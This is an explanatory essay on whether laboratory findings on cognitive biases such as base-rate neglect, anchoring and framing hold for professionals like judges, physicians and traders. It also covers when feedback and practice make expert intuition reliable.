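# Do laboratory findings on cognitive bias hold for experts, markets and high-stakes decisions?

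## What would make a laboratory bias finding hold outside the laboratory?

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of people's judgments or choices from a stated standard, such as the laws of probability. The errors tend in the same direction, so they do not cancel out across many people. Psychologists and economists have documented many biases since the early 1970s, mostly with short written problems that students or online volunteers answered for little or no pay. Commentators now use these findings to explain misdiagnoses, stock-market bubbles, the neglect of unlikely disasters and sometimes AI researchers' forecasts about their own field. In doing so, they assume that the laboratory results also hold in other settings, for other people and with more at stake.

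### A typical experiment and its standard

*Judgment under Uncertainty*, a 1974 paper by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, gave this research its best-known form. They argued that people judge probabilities with heuristics, mental rules of thumb that usually work well but sometimes produce severe errors. In one experiment they describe, participants read short personality sketches and gave the probability that each described an engineer. The experimenters had told some participants that the sketches came at random from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and had told others that the pool held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers.

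One sketch described a man called Dick as 30, married, childless, able and well liked, none of which bears on his profession. The right answer was therefore 70% for the first pool and 30% for the second, but participants in both conditions said 50%. When they had no sketch, they correctly answered 70% and 30%.

When a sketch hints at a profession, nobody knows the correct probability that the person is an engineer, but the experimenters didn't need it to test people's judgments. The odds of drawing an engineer are 7 to 3 in one pool and 3 to 7 in the other, so however much the sketch changes the odds, the final odds should differ between the pools by a factor of (7/3)², or about 5.4. Participants in the two conditions gave almost identical answers.

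In many bias experiments, the researcher varies one detail of a problem, assigns people at random to the versions, and compares the average answers with what the standard requires. When the problem is a short written case, researchers call the design a vignette experiment.

A laboratory bias finding depends on the researcher's standard being right for the task, and some critics doubt that it is. Baigelenov, Shukla and colleagues (2025) collect their arguments in *Are Cognitive Biases as Important as they Seem for Data Visualization?* The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, for instance, holds that how well a heuristic works depends on where it is used, and that nobody can fully apply the laws of probability under real uncertainty. On this view, a participant who departs from the researcher's standard may not have made a mistake.

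### The mammography problem

One problem recurs throughout this literature. David Eddy published the original in 1982, and *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) adapted it. Of women who attend routine screening at age forty, 1% have breast cancer. The probability of a positive mammogram is 80% for a woman with breast cancer and 9.6% for a woman without it. If a woman in this group has a positive mammogram, how likely is she to have breast cancer?

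The 1% is the base rate, the 80% is the hit rate and the 9.6% is the false alarm rate. Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, combines them:

P(cancer, given a positive result) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / 0.103 ≈ 7.8%

The same calculation is easier with counts of people. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 95 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, which is again 7.8%. A positive result raises a woman's probability of having cancer almost eightfold, but from only 1%.

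Base-rate neglect means giving too little weight to how common something is when judging a particular case. Here it produces answers that are far too high. Some people repeat the hit rate and say 80%, while others subtract the false alarm rate from the hit rate and say about 70%. Neither calculation uses the 1% base rate. Not every wrong answer comes from base-rate neglect, though. A person who multiplies 1% by 80% and stops there gets 0.8%, which takes account of the base rate but leaves out the false alarms.

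Gigerenzer and Hoffrage had 60 students at the University of Salzburg write out their working on 15 problems of this type. When the problems gave percentages, 69 of 433 answers (16%) followed Bayes' theorem and 67 repeated the hit rate. When the problems gave counts of people, 46% of answers followed Bayes' theorem.

Eddy reported that 95 out of 100 physicians put the answer between 70% and 80%. This is probably the most famous number in the field, but it deserves some caution, because *How to Improve the Diagnostic Inferences of Medical Experts* reports that he informally surveyed an unspecified group of physicians. Economists still use the problem. In *Cognitive Biases* (2023), Enke, Gneezy and colleagues gave it to students in Nairobi to test the effect of very large rewards.

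### The other biases

Anchoring means that people's numerical estimates tend to move toward a number they have just seen, even when that number is irrelevant. In an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman describe, an experimenter spun a wheel of fortune and asked participants whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was above or below the result, then asked for their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65.

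The gambler's fallacy is the expectation that a random sequence will reverse after a run of the same result. After a long run of red at roulette, most people think black is due, although each spin is independent of the last.

Calibration and coherence are two further measures of how good a set of probabilities is. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events they call 90% likely happen about nine times in ten. Tversky and Kahneman report that when researchers asked people for ranges that should contain the true value 98% of the time, the true value fell outside about 30% of the time. Coherence is how consistent a person's judgments are with one another and with the laws of probability. Giving a party a 60% chance of winning an election and a 60% chance of not winning it is incoherent whatever the result, though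 researchers dispute whether such incoherence does any harm.

Other biases concern choices. A framing effect occurs when describing the same facts in different words changes people's choices or judgments, as when more patients agree to an operation after hearing that 90 in 100 survive it than after hearing that 10 in 100 die. The sunk-cost effect occurs when people continue something because of what they have already spent on it, such as sitting through a dull film because the ticket was expensive.

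Status quo bias is the tendency to favour an option because it is presented as the existing state of affairs. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *Anomalies*, describe an experiment in which people imagined inheriting money from a great-uncle and chose how to invest it. In some versions, the great-uncle had already put much of the money into one of the options. Across many scenarios like this one, people chose an option more often when the text described it as the status quo.

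The endowment effect is people's tendency to ask more to give up an object than they would pay to get it. In the standard example, the same researchers gave some students at Simon Fraser University a coffee mug and asked what price they would sell it for. Other students had no mug and chose, at each price, between receiving a mug and receiving the money. Both groups faced the same choice between a mug and money, so economic theory predicts that they would value the mug equally. The median owner wanted $7.12, and the median chooser valued the mug at $3.12.

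Kahneman and colleagues explain the gap by loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. They put the ratio at about two to one for small and moderate sums. At that ratio, a person turns down a coin toss that pays $150 for heads and costs $100 for tails. Ericson and Fuster (2013) note in *The Endowment Effect* that researchers have since questioned how robust the effect is.

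### Four ways in which a result can fail to travel

External validity is the degree to which a result holds for people, tasks, outcomes and settings other than those studied. A result may hold for one target and fail for another, so external validity can only be judged for a specific target. Suppose a researcher has found base-rate neglect among students given the mammography problem, and the target is a radiologist at work in a hospital.

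Differences between the people in the laboratory and those outside it matter only if they change the size of the bias. Radiologists are older than students, for example, but that doesn't matter if the bias is the same at every age. They also know more about mammograms, which may change the bias. If the researcher has measured the traits that affect the bias, and her sample varies enough in them, she can reweight her results to resemble the target group.

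The task differs too. The student reads three percentages, while the radiologist looks at an image, remembers earlier patients, and may never see the base rate in print. Changing the task can have a large effect even when the facts stay the same, as the jump from 16% to 46% in Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's experiment shows.

Whether a finding holds also depends on how closely the laboratory measure is tied to the outcome people care about. The experimenter records a number on a page, whereas the patient cares whether she has a biopsy, and the two may be only loosely connected.

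Settings are the remaining dimension, and they include time, place, institutions and who else is in the room. Students work alone, while a hospital has protocols, second readers and lawyers. Settings cause the most trouble because an experiment provides no data on the effect of a feature that never varied in it. If every participant worked alone, reweighting their answers can't show what a second reader would have changed. The researcher then needs either a new experiment or a good theory of why the bias arises.

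### The standard objections

People who doubt that a laboratory bias holds outside the laboratory usually give one of five reasons to expect it to shrink or disappear there.

One argument against applying laboratory findings to experts is that they have relevant experience. A doctor has seen thousands of test results and a professional investor has priced thousands of shares, so neither has to reason from scratch, as a student does with an unfamiliar puzzle. A related argument applies to elite samples, meaning study participants who hold political or administrative power, such as legislators, diplomats or senior officials. They have come through a long selection process, and voters, parties or ministries may have chosen them partly for their judgment.

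Enke and colleagues quote the economist Richard Thaler, who in 1986 summed up how fellow economists dismissed laboratory results: "If the stakes are large enough, people will get it right." The reasoning is that attention takes effort, and people will make that effort when the stakes are large, but a student has no reason to make it for a question worth a dollar.

People learn from practice, but most laboratory participants meet a problem once and never find out whether they were right. People at work meet similar problems repeatedly and suffer the consequences of their mistakes. Kahneman and colleagues record an objection of this kind to the endowment effect. Knez, Smith and Williams suggested in 1985 that buyers and sellers in experiments were thoughtlessly applying a sensible bargaining habit of understating what they would pay and overstating what they would accept. Some economists expected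 such behaviour to disappear in a market with enough opportunity to learn.

One objection is that markets correct for individual bias. This can be true even if all the other objections are false, because it concerns prices, and a price can be right while most traders are wrong. Arbitrageurs profit from a wrong price by making trades that push it towards the right one. If a biased crowd bids a share worth $10 up to $12, a few clear-headed traders can sell it until the price falls back, making money at the crowd's expense.

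Cultures differ, so a bias found in one may not appear in another. Researchers call samples WEIRD when the participants come from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. The mug owners described above were students in Canada, and the people who solved the Bayesian problems were students in Austria. A bias that seems universal in such samples might come from a particular kind of schooling, or from growing up where shops have fixed prices.

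### Direction, size and consequence

"The bias holds for experts" can mean several things, and the evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that the effect has the same direction in the new group. Suppose a researcher repeats the wheel-of-fortune experiment with judges. The two median estimates were 20 percentage points apart among the original participants. A reliable gap of 4 points among the judges would support the claim that anchors affect judges too, but it would count against the stronger claim that the effect is the same size.

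To compare the size of a bias in elites and students, researchers need to give both groups the same task and recruit enough people in each. Elites are hard to recruit in large numbers. With 25 people in each version of an experiment, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the versions is about 0.55 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely individual answers spread). With 400 in each version, it is about 0.14. A study of fifty legislators that detects no bias may therefore be compatible both with no bias and with a bias as large as the one found in students.

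A bias can persist outside the laboratory without changing outcomes. A radiologist may put the chance of cancer at 75%, but if her hospital sends every woman with a positive mammogram for further tests, the next step is the same as if she had said 8%. Her error may still affect what she tells the patient. A modest bias can also have a large total effect when very many people make the same choice.

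Car insurance is one such case. Around 1990, drivers in both New Jersey and Pennsylvania could choose between a cheap policy that limited their right to sue and a more expensive one that preserved it. New Jersey made the cheap policy the default, and Pennsylvania the expensive one. Kahneman and colleagues report an experiment by Hershey and others in which people chose under one state's rules or the other's. When people had to ask for the full right to sue, 23% bought it, and when it was the default, 53% kept it. Kahneman and colleagues call this a framing manipulation, though it fits status quo bias just as well.

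Kahneman and colleagues also reported that 83% of actual New Jersey drivers had stayed with their default, the cheap policy. That figure comes from real purchases, but on its own it does not establish even the direction of the default's effect, since New Jersey's drivers might have preferred the cheap policy under any rules. Establishing the direction also requires Pennsylvania's figure and some assurance that the two states' drivers were otherwise alike. Measuring the default's effect on premiums and on injured people's compensation would require still more data.

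### Averages and individuals

We can learn little about any one person from an average effect. In another experiment that Kahneman and colleagues report, half of a class of 63 students received a pen, and everyone later chose between a pen and two chocolate bars. Of those who already had a pen, 56% chose the pen, compared with 24% of the others. The average effect of ownership was 32 percentage points, which is large for the field.

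Suppose that owning a pen never makes a student less willing to choose it. Then 24% of the class would take the pen in either condition, and 44% would take the chocolate in either condition. Ownership changes the choice of only the remaining 32%, so about two in three students are unaffected. Nobody can tell which students are unaffected, because each chose under only one condition.

Estimates can vary just as widely. In 1978 Casscells and colleagues gave students and physicians at Harvard Medical School a disease problem much like the mammography one. *How to Improve the Diagnostic Inferences of Medical Experts* reports that 27 of the 60 answered 95%, while 11 gave the correct answer of about 2%. The mean of such answers describes almost nobody, because one person may be wrong by 93 percentage points and another exactly right.

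## Do professionals show the classic biases in their own field?

Since about 1980, researchers have rewritten the classic problems as legal, medical and commercial cases and given them to people who make such judgments for a living. In most of these experiments, the professionals made the same errors as students. It is less clear whether their errors are as large. Professionals did somewhat better than novices in some experiments and worse in a few.

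### Estate agents and list prices

In a well-known 1987 experiment, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had students and estate agents tour and appraise a house, and varied the list price they saw. In both groups, people who saw a higher list price gave the same house a higher value. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, stresses that the agents made this error outside the laboratory, in a real setting with plenty of information.

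A list price is a more reasonable anchor than a wheel of fortune. *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015) points out that the sticker price of a new car is a good first estimate of what a buyer will pay, even though buyers expect to pay less. List prices of houses usually carry similar information, so the agents may have relied on them out of a habit that is sensible in other settings. But this defeats the purpose of an appraisal, which is to value the house independently of what the seller is asking.

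Researchers often measure anchoring by dividing the gap between two groups' average estimates by the gap between the anchors they saw. The resulting index is 0% if people ignored the anchor and 100% if their estimates moved one for one with it. In Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment, the anchors were 55 points apart and the median estimates 20 points apart, which gives an index of 36%. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, a later field experiment, reports an index of 67% for estate agents. A number that looks relevant should affect estimates more than one from a wheel, so the higher index doesn't mean that agents are more gullible than students.

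Expertise seems to change which anchors work. *How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision* describes earlier experiments in which more precise prices anchored amateurs more strongly, but very precise prices could backfire with experts. In one experiment, estate agents negotiated over a house listed at €978,781.63, and they presumably knew that nobody can value a house to the cent.

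### Judges and irrelevant numbers

Judges have to choose a number when they set damages or a prison term, and the law rarely specifies exactly what it should be. *Inside the Judicial Mind* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2001) tested 167 American federal magistrate judges for five biases. In the anchoring problem, the judges read about a serious injury and decided how much to award the plaintiff. Half first ruled on a motion to dismiss, in which the defendant argued that the damages fell short of the $75,000 minimum for a federal court.

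*The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making* (Berthet, 2022), a review of research on management, finance, medicine and law, describes judges who were influenced by a motion that had no bearing on what an injury was worth. Those who had ruled on the motion awarded $882,000 on average, 29% less than the $1,249,000 average among the others.

Birte Englich and Thomas Mussweiler gave criminal trial judges a case in which the prosecutor demanded either 34 or 12 months in prison. Berthet reports average sentences of 24.4 and 17.6 months, respectively. The difference between the sentences was 31% of the difference between the demands, an anchoring index close to that for the wheel of fortune. The prosecutor's demand affected experienced judges as much as inexperienced ones.

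A prosecutor's demand may tell a judge something about how serious a crime is, so some of its influence on the sentence could be reasonable. Englich, Mussweiler and Fritz Strack ruled that out in 2006 by setting the demand with a throw of dice. According to a column on interest.co.nz, the average sentence was 8 months from judges who rolled a 9 and 5 months from those who rolled a 3.

*Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2017) reports that judges awarded eight times as much to a plaintiff who mentioned a television court show in which someone like her had received $415,300. In an unpublished experiment it also describes, municipal judges fined a nightclub three times as much when its name was Club 11,866 as when it was Club 58. Judges who sentenced in months gave terms about 40% shorter than judges who sentenced the same defendant in years.

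Single experiments like these can mislead because journals publish striking results more readily than null results, which makes the average published result too high. A meta-analysis pools many experiments and can estimate how much this publication bias matters. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of the whole anchoring literature, finds extensive publication bias but concludes that the anchoring effect remains large after correcting for it. It also finds that the effect shrinks or vanishes when the anchor is a random number or one that people happen to see.

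That finding should lower our confidence in the dice and nightclub results, the most quotable ones about judges. We can be more confident about the effect of the prosecutor's demand, since it is neither random nor incidental. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues pooled the experiments on legal decisions in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (2021). They warn that anchors may make court rulings biased or erratic, but their results suggest that the effect's strength depends on several features of the situation. Lawmakers could use those features to limit harmful anchors, and lawyers to calibrate their demands.

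The 2001 experiment also included a legal version of the mammography problem. A barrel at a warehouse injures a passer-by, and the judge must say how likely it is that the warehouse was negligent. Suppose that the warehouse is negligent 1 time in 1,000, that an accident happens 90% of the time when it is negligent, and that one happens 1% of the time when it is careful. Then

P(negligent, given an accident) = (0.001 × 0.90) / (0.001 × 0.90 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 8%

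Over 40% of the judges put the probability of negligence above 75%, and a similar share correctly put it below 25%. Rachlinski and Wistrich, as well as Berthet, print the two small rates in reverse order, which would make the right answer 90%. Rachlinski and Wistrich's answer of 8.4% makes sense only with the order used here.

The judges who gave high answers committed what Guthrie and colleagues call the inverse fallacy. They treated the chance of an accident given negligence as if it were the chance of negligence given an accident. Judges had made the same mistake in real cases long before psychologists tested them for it. For over a century, a doctrine in American case law let courts infer negligence from an accident without asking how rare negligence is.

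All five biases significantly affected the judges, but Guthrie and colleagues considered them somewhat less susceptible than lay people to the inverse fallacy and to framing. Rachlinski and colleagues also cite a comparison in which juries' punitive damages awards were more erratic than judges'. They say that experience reduces anchoring without removing it, but experience made no difference in the German sentencing experiment.

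### Physicians and the wording of risks

In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues described the same treatment in terms of either survival or death, and found that the wording changed the choices of patients, medical students and physicians. Later studies of framing effects in medicine have had uneven results. A systematic review by Blumenthal-Barby and Krieger (2015), cited by Berthet, covered 213 studies of bias in medical decisions. Of the 72 that tested gain and loss wording, 28 found an effect, 28 found one only in some subgroup and 16 found none.

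Another change of wording, from absolute to relative risk, has a more reliable effect. If a drug cuts the risk of dying from 2% to 1%, a company can say that it saves one patient in a hundred or that it halves the risk. In 25 of 29 studies, people chose a treatment more readily when they heard the relative version. In a 2011 experiment, doctors' ratings of a hypothetical drug's effectiveness depended on whether researchers presented its results as survival, mortality or a relative reduction in mortality.

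Only 73 of the 213 studies looked at medical personnel, so much of what reviewers call bias in medical decision-making concerns other people, such as patients. Counting positive and negative studies also gives little information about the size of an effect.

Doctors in specialist training (residents) have also shown availability bias, the tendency to judge something likely because examples come easily to mind. Mamede and colleagues (2010) had first- and second-year internal medicine residents evaluate the proposed diagnoses for six cases based on real patients. The residents then quickly diagnosed eight new cases. Four of these resembled cases they had just seen but had a different cause. Second-year residents were less accurate on these four than on the other new cases, because they tended to repeat the earlier diagnosis.

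Direct comparisons of doctors with novices have produced conflicting results. Christensen and colleagues (1991) gave medical students, residents and physicians twelve choices between surgery and medical treatment. The wording significantly affected the choices of the residents and physicians, but not those of the students. This doesn't establish that the groups differ, because the effect on students may have missed significance only because there were too few of them or their answers varied too much. Mizrahi quotes a 2001 study that found no evidence that students and experienced clinicians differ in this way.

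### Why an expert might be more prone to framing

Fuzzy-trace theory, which the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed, predicts that experts will sometimes show more bias than novices. Most theories of decision-making predict the opposite, for example that training makes doctors less sensitive to wording. People show a framing effect when they respond differently to two equivalent descriptions. On the usual view, this comes from quick, intuitive thinking, and people who know a subject well should notice that the descriptions are equivalent. Helm, McCormick and Reyna apply fuzzy-trace theory to physicians, judges and intelligence officers in *Expert Decision making*.

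According to the theory, people who read a fact store two things in parallel: a verbatim representation of the exact words and numbers, such as "a 20% chance of death", and the gist, or meaning, which here is a high risk. A 20% chance of snow has the same number but a different gist, because most people would call it low. When people decide, they prefer the simplest gist that separates the options, such as some risk versus no risk, and turn to finer distinctions only if that fails. They rely more on gist as they gain experience in a field, provided the experience teaches them why things happen there.

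Tversky and Kahneman's best-known framing problem shows how gist can produce a bias. A disease will kill 600 people unless the authorities act. In the gain version, one programme saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the certain option. In the loss version, 400 people die for certain under one programme, and the other has a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 die. Most people choose the gamble, although the outcomes and probabilities are the same as in the gain version.

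According to fuzzy-trace theory, the switch happens because people reduce each option to its simplest gist. In the gain version, they choose between saving some people and either saving some or saving none. Saving some is better than saving none, so they choose the certain option. In the loss version, they choose between some people dying and either some dying or none dying. Only the gamble offers a chance that nobody dies, so they take it.

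In 2014, Reyna and colleagues tested why framing effects occur by leaving out half of the gamble. In the gain version, some participants chose between saving 200 people for certain and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, which emphasises the contrast between some and none. Others chose between saving 200 for certain and a one-third chance of saving 600, which removes that contrast and leaves only numbers to compare. The introduction to the problem contained the missing half, and participants said they understood it. Framing effects were pronounced with the first wording and disappeared with the second. If they came simply from how people feel about gains and losses, they should have appeared with both wordings, since each had a gain version and a loss version.

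The participants were intelligence agents, college students and adults who had finished college. With the full wording, the agents showed larger framing effects than the students did. The agents' effects with that wording were about as large as the students' effects with the wording that emphasised some and none. The agents were also more confident in their answers than either other group.

The agents' results are good evidence for the theory's account of framing, but weaker evidence that intelligence work makes people more biased. Their framing effects were only marginally larger than those of the other adults, so age and ordinary experience may account for most of the difference between agents and students. The problems also weren't intelligence work. Helm and colleagues define the agents' expertise generously, counting these problems as within it because they involved risks to lives and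 other valued outcomes.

The results for judges don't fully fit the theory either. A settlement offer is a certain outcome and a trial is a gamble, so choosing between them is a framing problem in a judge's own field. The theory predicts that judges should be more susceptible to framing here than lay people, but Guthrie and colleagues found them somewhat less susceptible. The comparison isn't decisive, because a decisive test would have to give judges and lay people identical problems, and Helm and colleagues themselves call for such research.

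The theory explains how experts can be more biased and still better at their jobs. In a study of chest pain by Reyna and Lloyd, cardiologists made more accurate diagnoses than general physicians while using less information. They also made cruder decisions about admission, mostly sending patients home or to intensive care, while the generalists used several levels of care in between. Customs officers judging which airline passengers were likely to be smuggling drugs relied mainly on the flight's origin, while novices weighed several cues and ranked them less consistently. In both cases the experts had learned which information matters, but the same habit of simplifying a problem can mislead them when someone else chooses how it is worded.

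### Traders, managers and finance executives

In finance, professionals have shown both more and less bias than novices. Michael Haigh and John List (2005) compared futures traders with students on myopic loss aversion. Loss-averse investors who frequently check their holdings see many small losses, so they take less risk than they would if they looked only at the long run. The traders showed this pattern more strongly than the students. Kaustia, Alho and Puttonen (2008) found less anchoring in financial professionals' estimates of stock returns than in novices' estimates. Berthet cites their work as evidence that institutional investors are prone to various biases, but less so than individuals.

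The two results don't conflict, because they concern different biases. A professional who knows past share returns can start from those, while a student has little to go on except the anchor. Knowing past returns does much less to change how a loss feels.

Professionals can also be poorly calibrated in their own field. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey surveyed senior finance executives every quarter from 2001 to 2011, and Berthet summarises the results. Each executive gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the American stock market's return over the next year. The actual return fell inside the range only 36% of the time. The ranges were 14.5 percentage points wide on average, whereas a range covering the middle 80% of past returns would have been 42.2 points wide. All the executives in a survey were predicting the same return, so a single crash could make many of them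 wrong. But even in the calmest quarters, only 59% of the returns fell inside the ranges.

In management, Hodgkinson and colleagues (1999) asked students to act as company board members and choose a strategy. When the case emphasised gains, 45.5% chose the safer strategy, against 9% when it emphasised losses. Among students who first drew a diagram of the causes and effects they saw in the case, 36.4% chose the safer strategy under each wording. Senior managers at a bank showed the same pattern. The percentages are all multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that the groups were small, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

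### Philosophers and thought experiments

Moral philosophers are an unusual test case because part of their expertise is judging short hypothetical cases, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley that will kill five people onto a track where it will kill one. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in 2012 that the order in which professional philosophers read such cases changed their moral judgments, as it did for other people. In a 2015 follow-up, order and framing effects persisted among highly expert philosophers who already knew the scenarios.

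Skill with words doesn't seem to protect philosophers from bias either. Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases* describes an experiment by Eugen Fischer and colleagues, who compared philosophers with psychology undergraduates. The philosophers were better at suppressing inferences that a word usually supports but that don't fit its context, but they were no less prone to the bias this skill should prevent. One reader objected that philosophers who work on other topics are laypeople on this one. That objection applies to many studies of experts, including the one of intelligence agents, because researchers choose participants by occupation and assume the task is part of that occupation.

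Mizrahi argues from results like these that experts have much the same biases as novices, so we can't justify treating expert opinion as evidence by saying that experts lack those biases. This is reasonable, but it leaves open whether expert opinion deserves trust on other grounds. Reyna and Lloyd's cardiologists diagnosed chest pain more accurately than generalists, whatever their susceptibility to framing. Mizrahi's own literature search also turned up differences in bias. Some studies found biases that only experts show, such as difficulty ignoring knowledge that others lack, while another found that non-experts were more likely to favour whichever brand they were considering.

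### How the evidence differs by field

Berthet rates the evidence from finance highest because it comes mainly from records of real trades. He puts medicine and law at a middle level because researchers there have relied on vignette experiments. Management researchers have used vignettes to study framing and records of real decisions to study the overconfidence of chief executives. Most of the finance records, however, concern individual investors trading for themselves, so finance has much less evidence about bias in professionals.

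Much of the writing on management consists of anecdotes. In one, the head of the American retailer Montgomery Ward expected a depression after the Second World War because there had been one after the First, so he refused to expand and permanently lost ground to Sears. Knowing that he was wrong makes it easy to name a bias that would explain his decision, but we would probably have called the same reasoning prudent if a depression had come.

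Zwaan and colleagues (2017) measured how much knowing a case's outcome affects the number of biases physicians see in it. They gave 37 physicians eight written cases and a list of biases, and asked which ones were at work. The physicians found an average of 3.45 biases per case when the outcome implied that the diagnosis had been wrong, and 1.75 when it implied that the diagnosis had been right. Studies that look for biases by reviewing known medical errors will therefore find too many, which is a good reason to prefer experiments, even artificial ones.

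### Do written cases make professionals look worse than they are?

A judge in a real trial hears witnesses, reads a file and listens to lawyers on both sides. A vignette replaces all this with a few paragraphs, in which an irrelevant number may be the only number. If a professional's skill lies in using the cues that the researcher has left out, the experiment gives them no chance to use it. Judges make this argument when they dismiss research on judicial bias. Berthet has some sympathy with it, noting that 90% of judges fail a well-known card puzzle about testing a rule, but that this alone doesn't show how they weigh evidence at work.

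Rachlinski and Wistrich report that judges did only slightly better when researchers turned the card puzzle into a dispute over which documents one side must hand to the other. Familiar subject matter therefore didn't help much, though this version was still a written puzzle without the other cues judges would have in a case.

A better reply is that judges who see a high sentencing demand and judges who see a low one lack the same cues, so the missing cues can't explain why their sentences differ. But the lack of cues can explain why the judges were unsure, and unsure people may rely more on an anchor. The objection is therefore mostly about the size of the effect. After a full trial, the anchor might shift judges' sentences by one month instead of seven.

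The list price influenced Northcraft and Neale's agents even though they had walked through the house. The finance executives were predicting a real market rather than responding to a vignette. Crowley and colleagues (2013) came closer to ordinary medical work by having pathologists examine digital slides while a computer recorded their reasoning. The program recorded availability bias when a pathologist wrongly gave a case the diagnosis that had been correct for the previous two. Realistic studies haven't established how common the biases are, however. In a review that Berthet cites, estimates from the three most comprehensive studies, including Crowley's, ranged from 8% to 76% for availability bias and from 6% to 88% for anchoring.

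Real work adds cues that can reduce a bias, but it also adds long lists, tiredness and pressure to finish, so we can't assume that it always makes the bias smaller. Rachlinski and Wistrich suggest that stress may push judges towards simpler strategies. They accept that it is less certain whether judges use the same shortcuts in actual cases, though court records can help to answer this. They also think that researchers have concentrated too much on judges' failings, and they know of no study that gives a usable estimate of how many cases are decided wrongly.

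Whether a bias affects the outcome also depends on the kind of decision. In three experiments, about 900 American judges assessed whether the police had good enough grounds for a search. Some ruled on a warrant request, and others on a search that had already turned up incriminating evidence. Helm and colleagues report that knowing the result changed the judges' estimates of what the search was likely to find, but not their rulings. A shift in the estimate changes a yes-or-no ruling only when the case is close, but even a small anchoring effect on a prison sentence adds to the time someone serves.

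## When do experience and training remove a bias?

List prices influence experienced estate agents, and prosecutors' demands influence experienced judges, yet practice makes some other professionals very accurate. Much of the difference depends on whether people regularly find out in their work that they were wrong. Short training courses can also reduce biases, but there is less evidence for this, and most of it comes from tasks similar to those used in the training.

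### The conditions for reliable intuition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while the psychologist Gary Klein studied experts whose intuition served them well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they tried to establish when to trust a professional's intuition and were surprised to agree on most points.

Klein found that fire commanders rarely compare options. They usually think of one plan, imagine carrying it out, and change or drop it if they foresee a problem. In another study, nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they couldn't explain how. When researchers asked them about particular babies, they found that the nurses were using some signs that hadn't yet appeared in the medical literature.

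Kahneman and Klein treat this kind of intuition as recognition, much like seeing that a friend is tired. It develops only if the environment contains regular cues and people can learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Babies who are about to fall ill, for example, look different from those who aren't. People can also learn from uncertain cues. In bridge and poker, a skilled player's good bets sometimes lose, but they win often enough for the player to learn which bets are good.

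Share prices are too unpredictable to meet the first condition. Traders act on any public information that would help predict how a share will do, and the price comes to reflect it, so even a trader with thirty years' experience has had little to learn from. Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century physician often suspected that particular patients were about to develop typhoid, and he checked by feeling their tongues. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

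*Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) argued that researchers disagreed about how competent experts are because they had studied different kinds of task. Decision researchers had mostly studied experts who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had studied experts in stable fields such as physics. Shanteau found that livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, accountants and insurance analysts performed well, while stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Experts tended to do well when they judged things rather than people, met the same problem repeatedly, and received feedback.

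Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists, because they were good at some parts of their job and bad at others. An auditor may be good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Asking whether a particular task meets the conditions is therefore more useful than asking whether a person is an expert.

These conditions help to explain the results for judges and estate agents. A judge can't learn from later events that 24 months was too long a sentence, so it isn't surprising that experienced German judges were as susceptible to the prosecutor's demand as inexperienced ones. An estate agent does learn what a house sells for, but the list price may have influenced the buyer too. If so, the sale will seem to confirm an appraisal that relied too heavily on the list price.

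### Weather forecasters and bridge players

Weather forecasters are the standard example of professionals with good feedback. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and then makes another forecast of the same kind. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler reported in 1977 that American forecasters' stated chances of rain closely matched how often it rained. Gideon Keren found in 1987 that expert bridge players were similarly well calibrated about whether they would make their contracts, while amateurs were overconfident.

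Good calibration alone doesn't prove much skill. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every day will be perfectly calibrated but won't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Good calibration does mean, however, that these professionals largely avoid the overconfidence of the finance executives who predicted stock-market returns. The executives had to wait a year for each result, and they could learn little from one year's return about whether their range was too narrow.

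Kahneman and Klein note that even weather forecasters predict temperature and rain more successfully than hail. They add that weather forecasters and engineers typically refuse to judge matters outside their competence, whereas finance professionals and intelligence analysts are often confident about long-term questions on which they have had little feedback. These professionals may have earned their confidence on short-term questions and extended it to long-term ones.

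People can also stay confident after feedback shows that their judgments are poor. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure that he could tell who would succeed. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

### Are the two conditions enough?

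Most evidence for these conditions comes from comparing occupations, which differ in many other ways. A laboratory experiment by Goodie and Fantino (1999), summarised in *Expertise and bias*, gives more direct support. Participants showed substantial base-rate neglect at first, but their choices became nearly optimal over 1,600 trials.

Few professionals get practice like that. At the rates in the mammography problem, a radiologist would have to screen about 15,500 women to see 1,600 positive results. She would also have to learn each final diagnosis soon enough to connect it with her own judgment.

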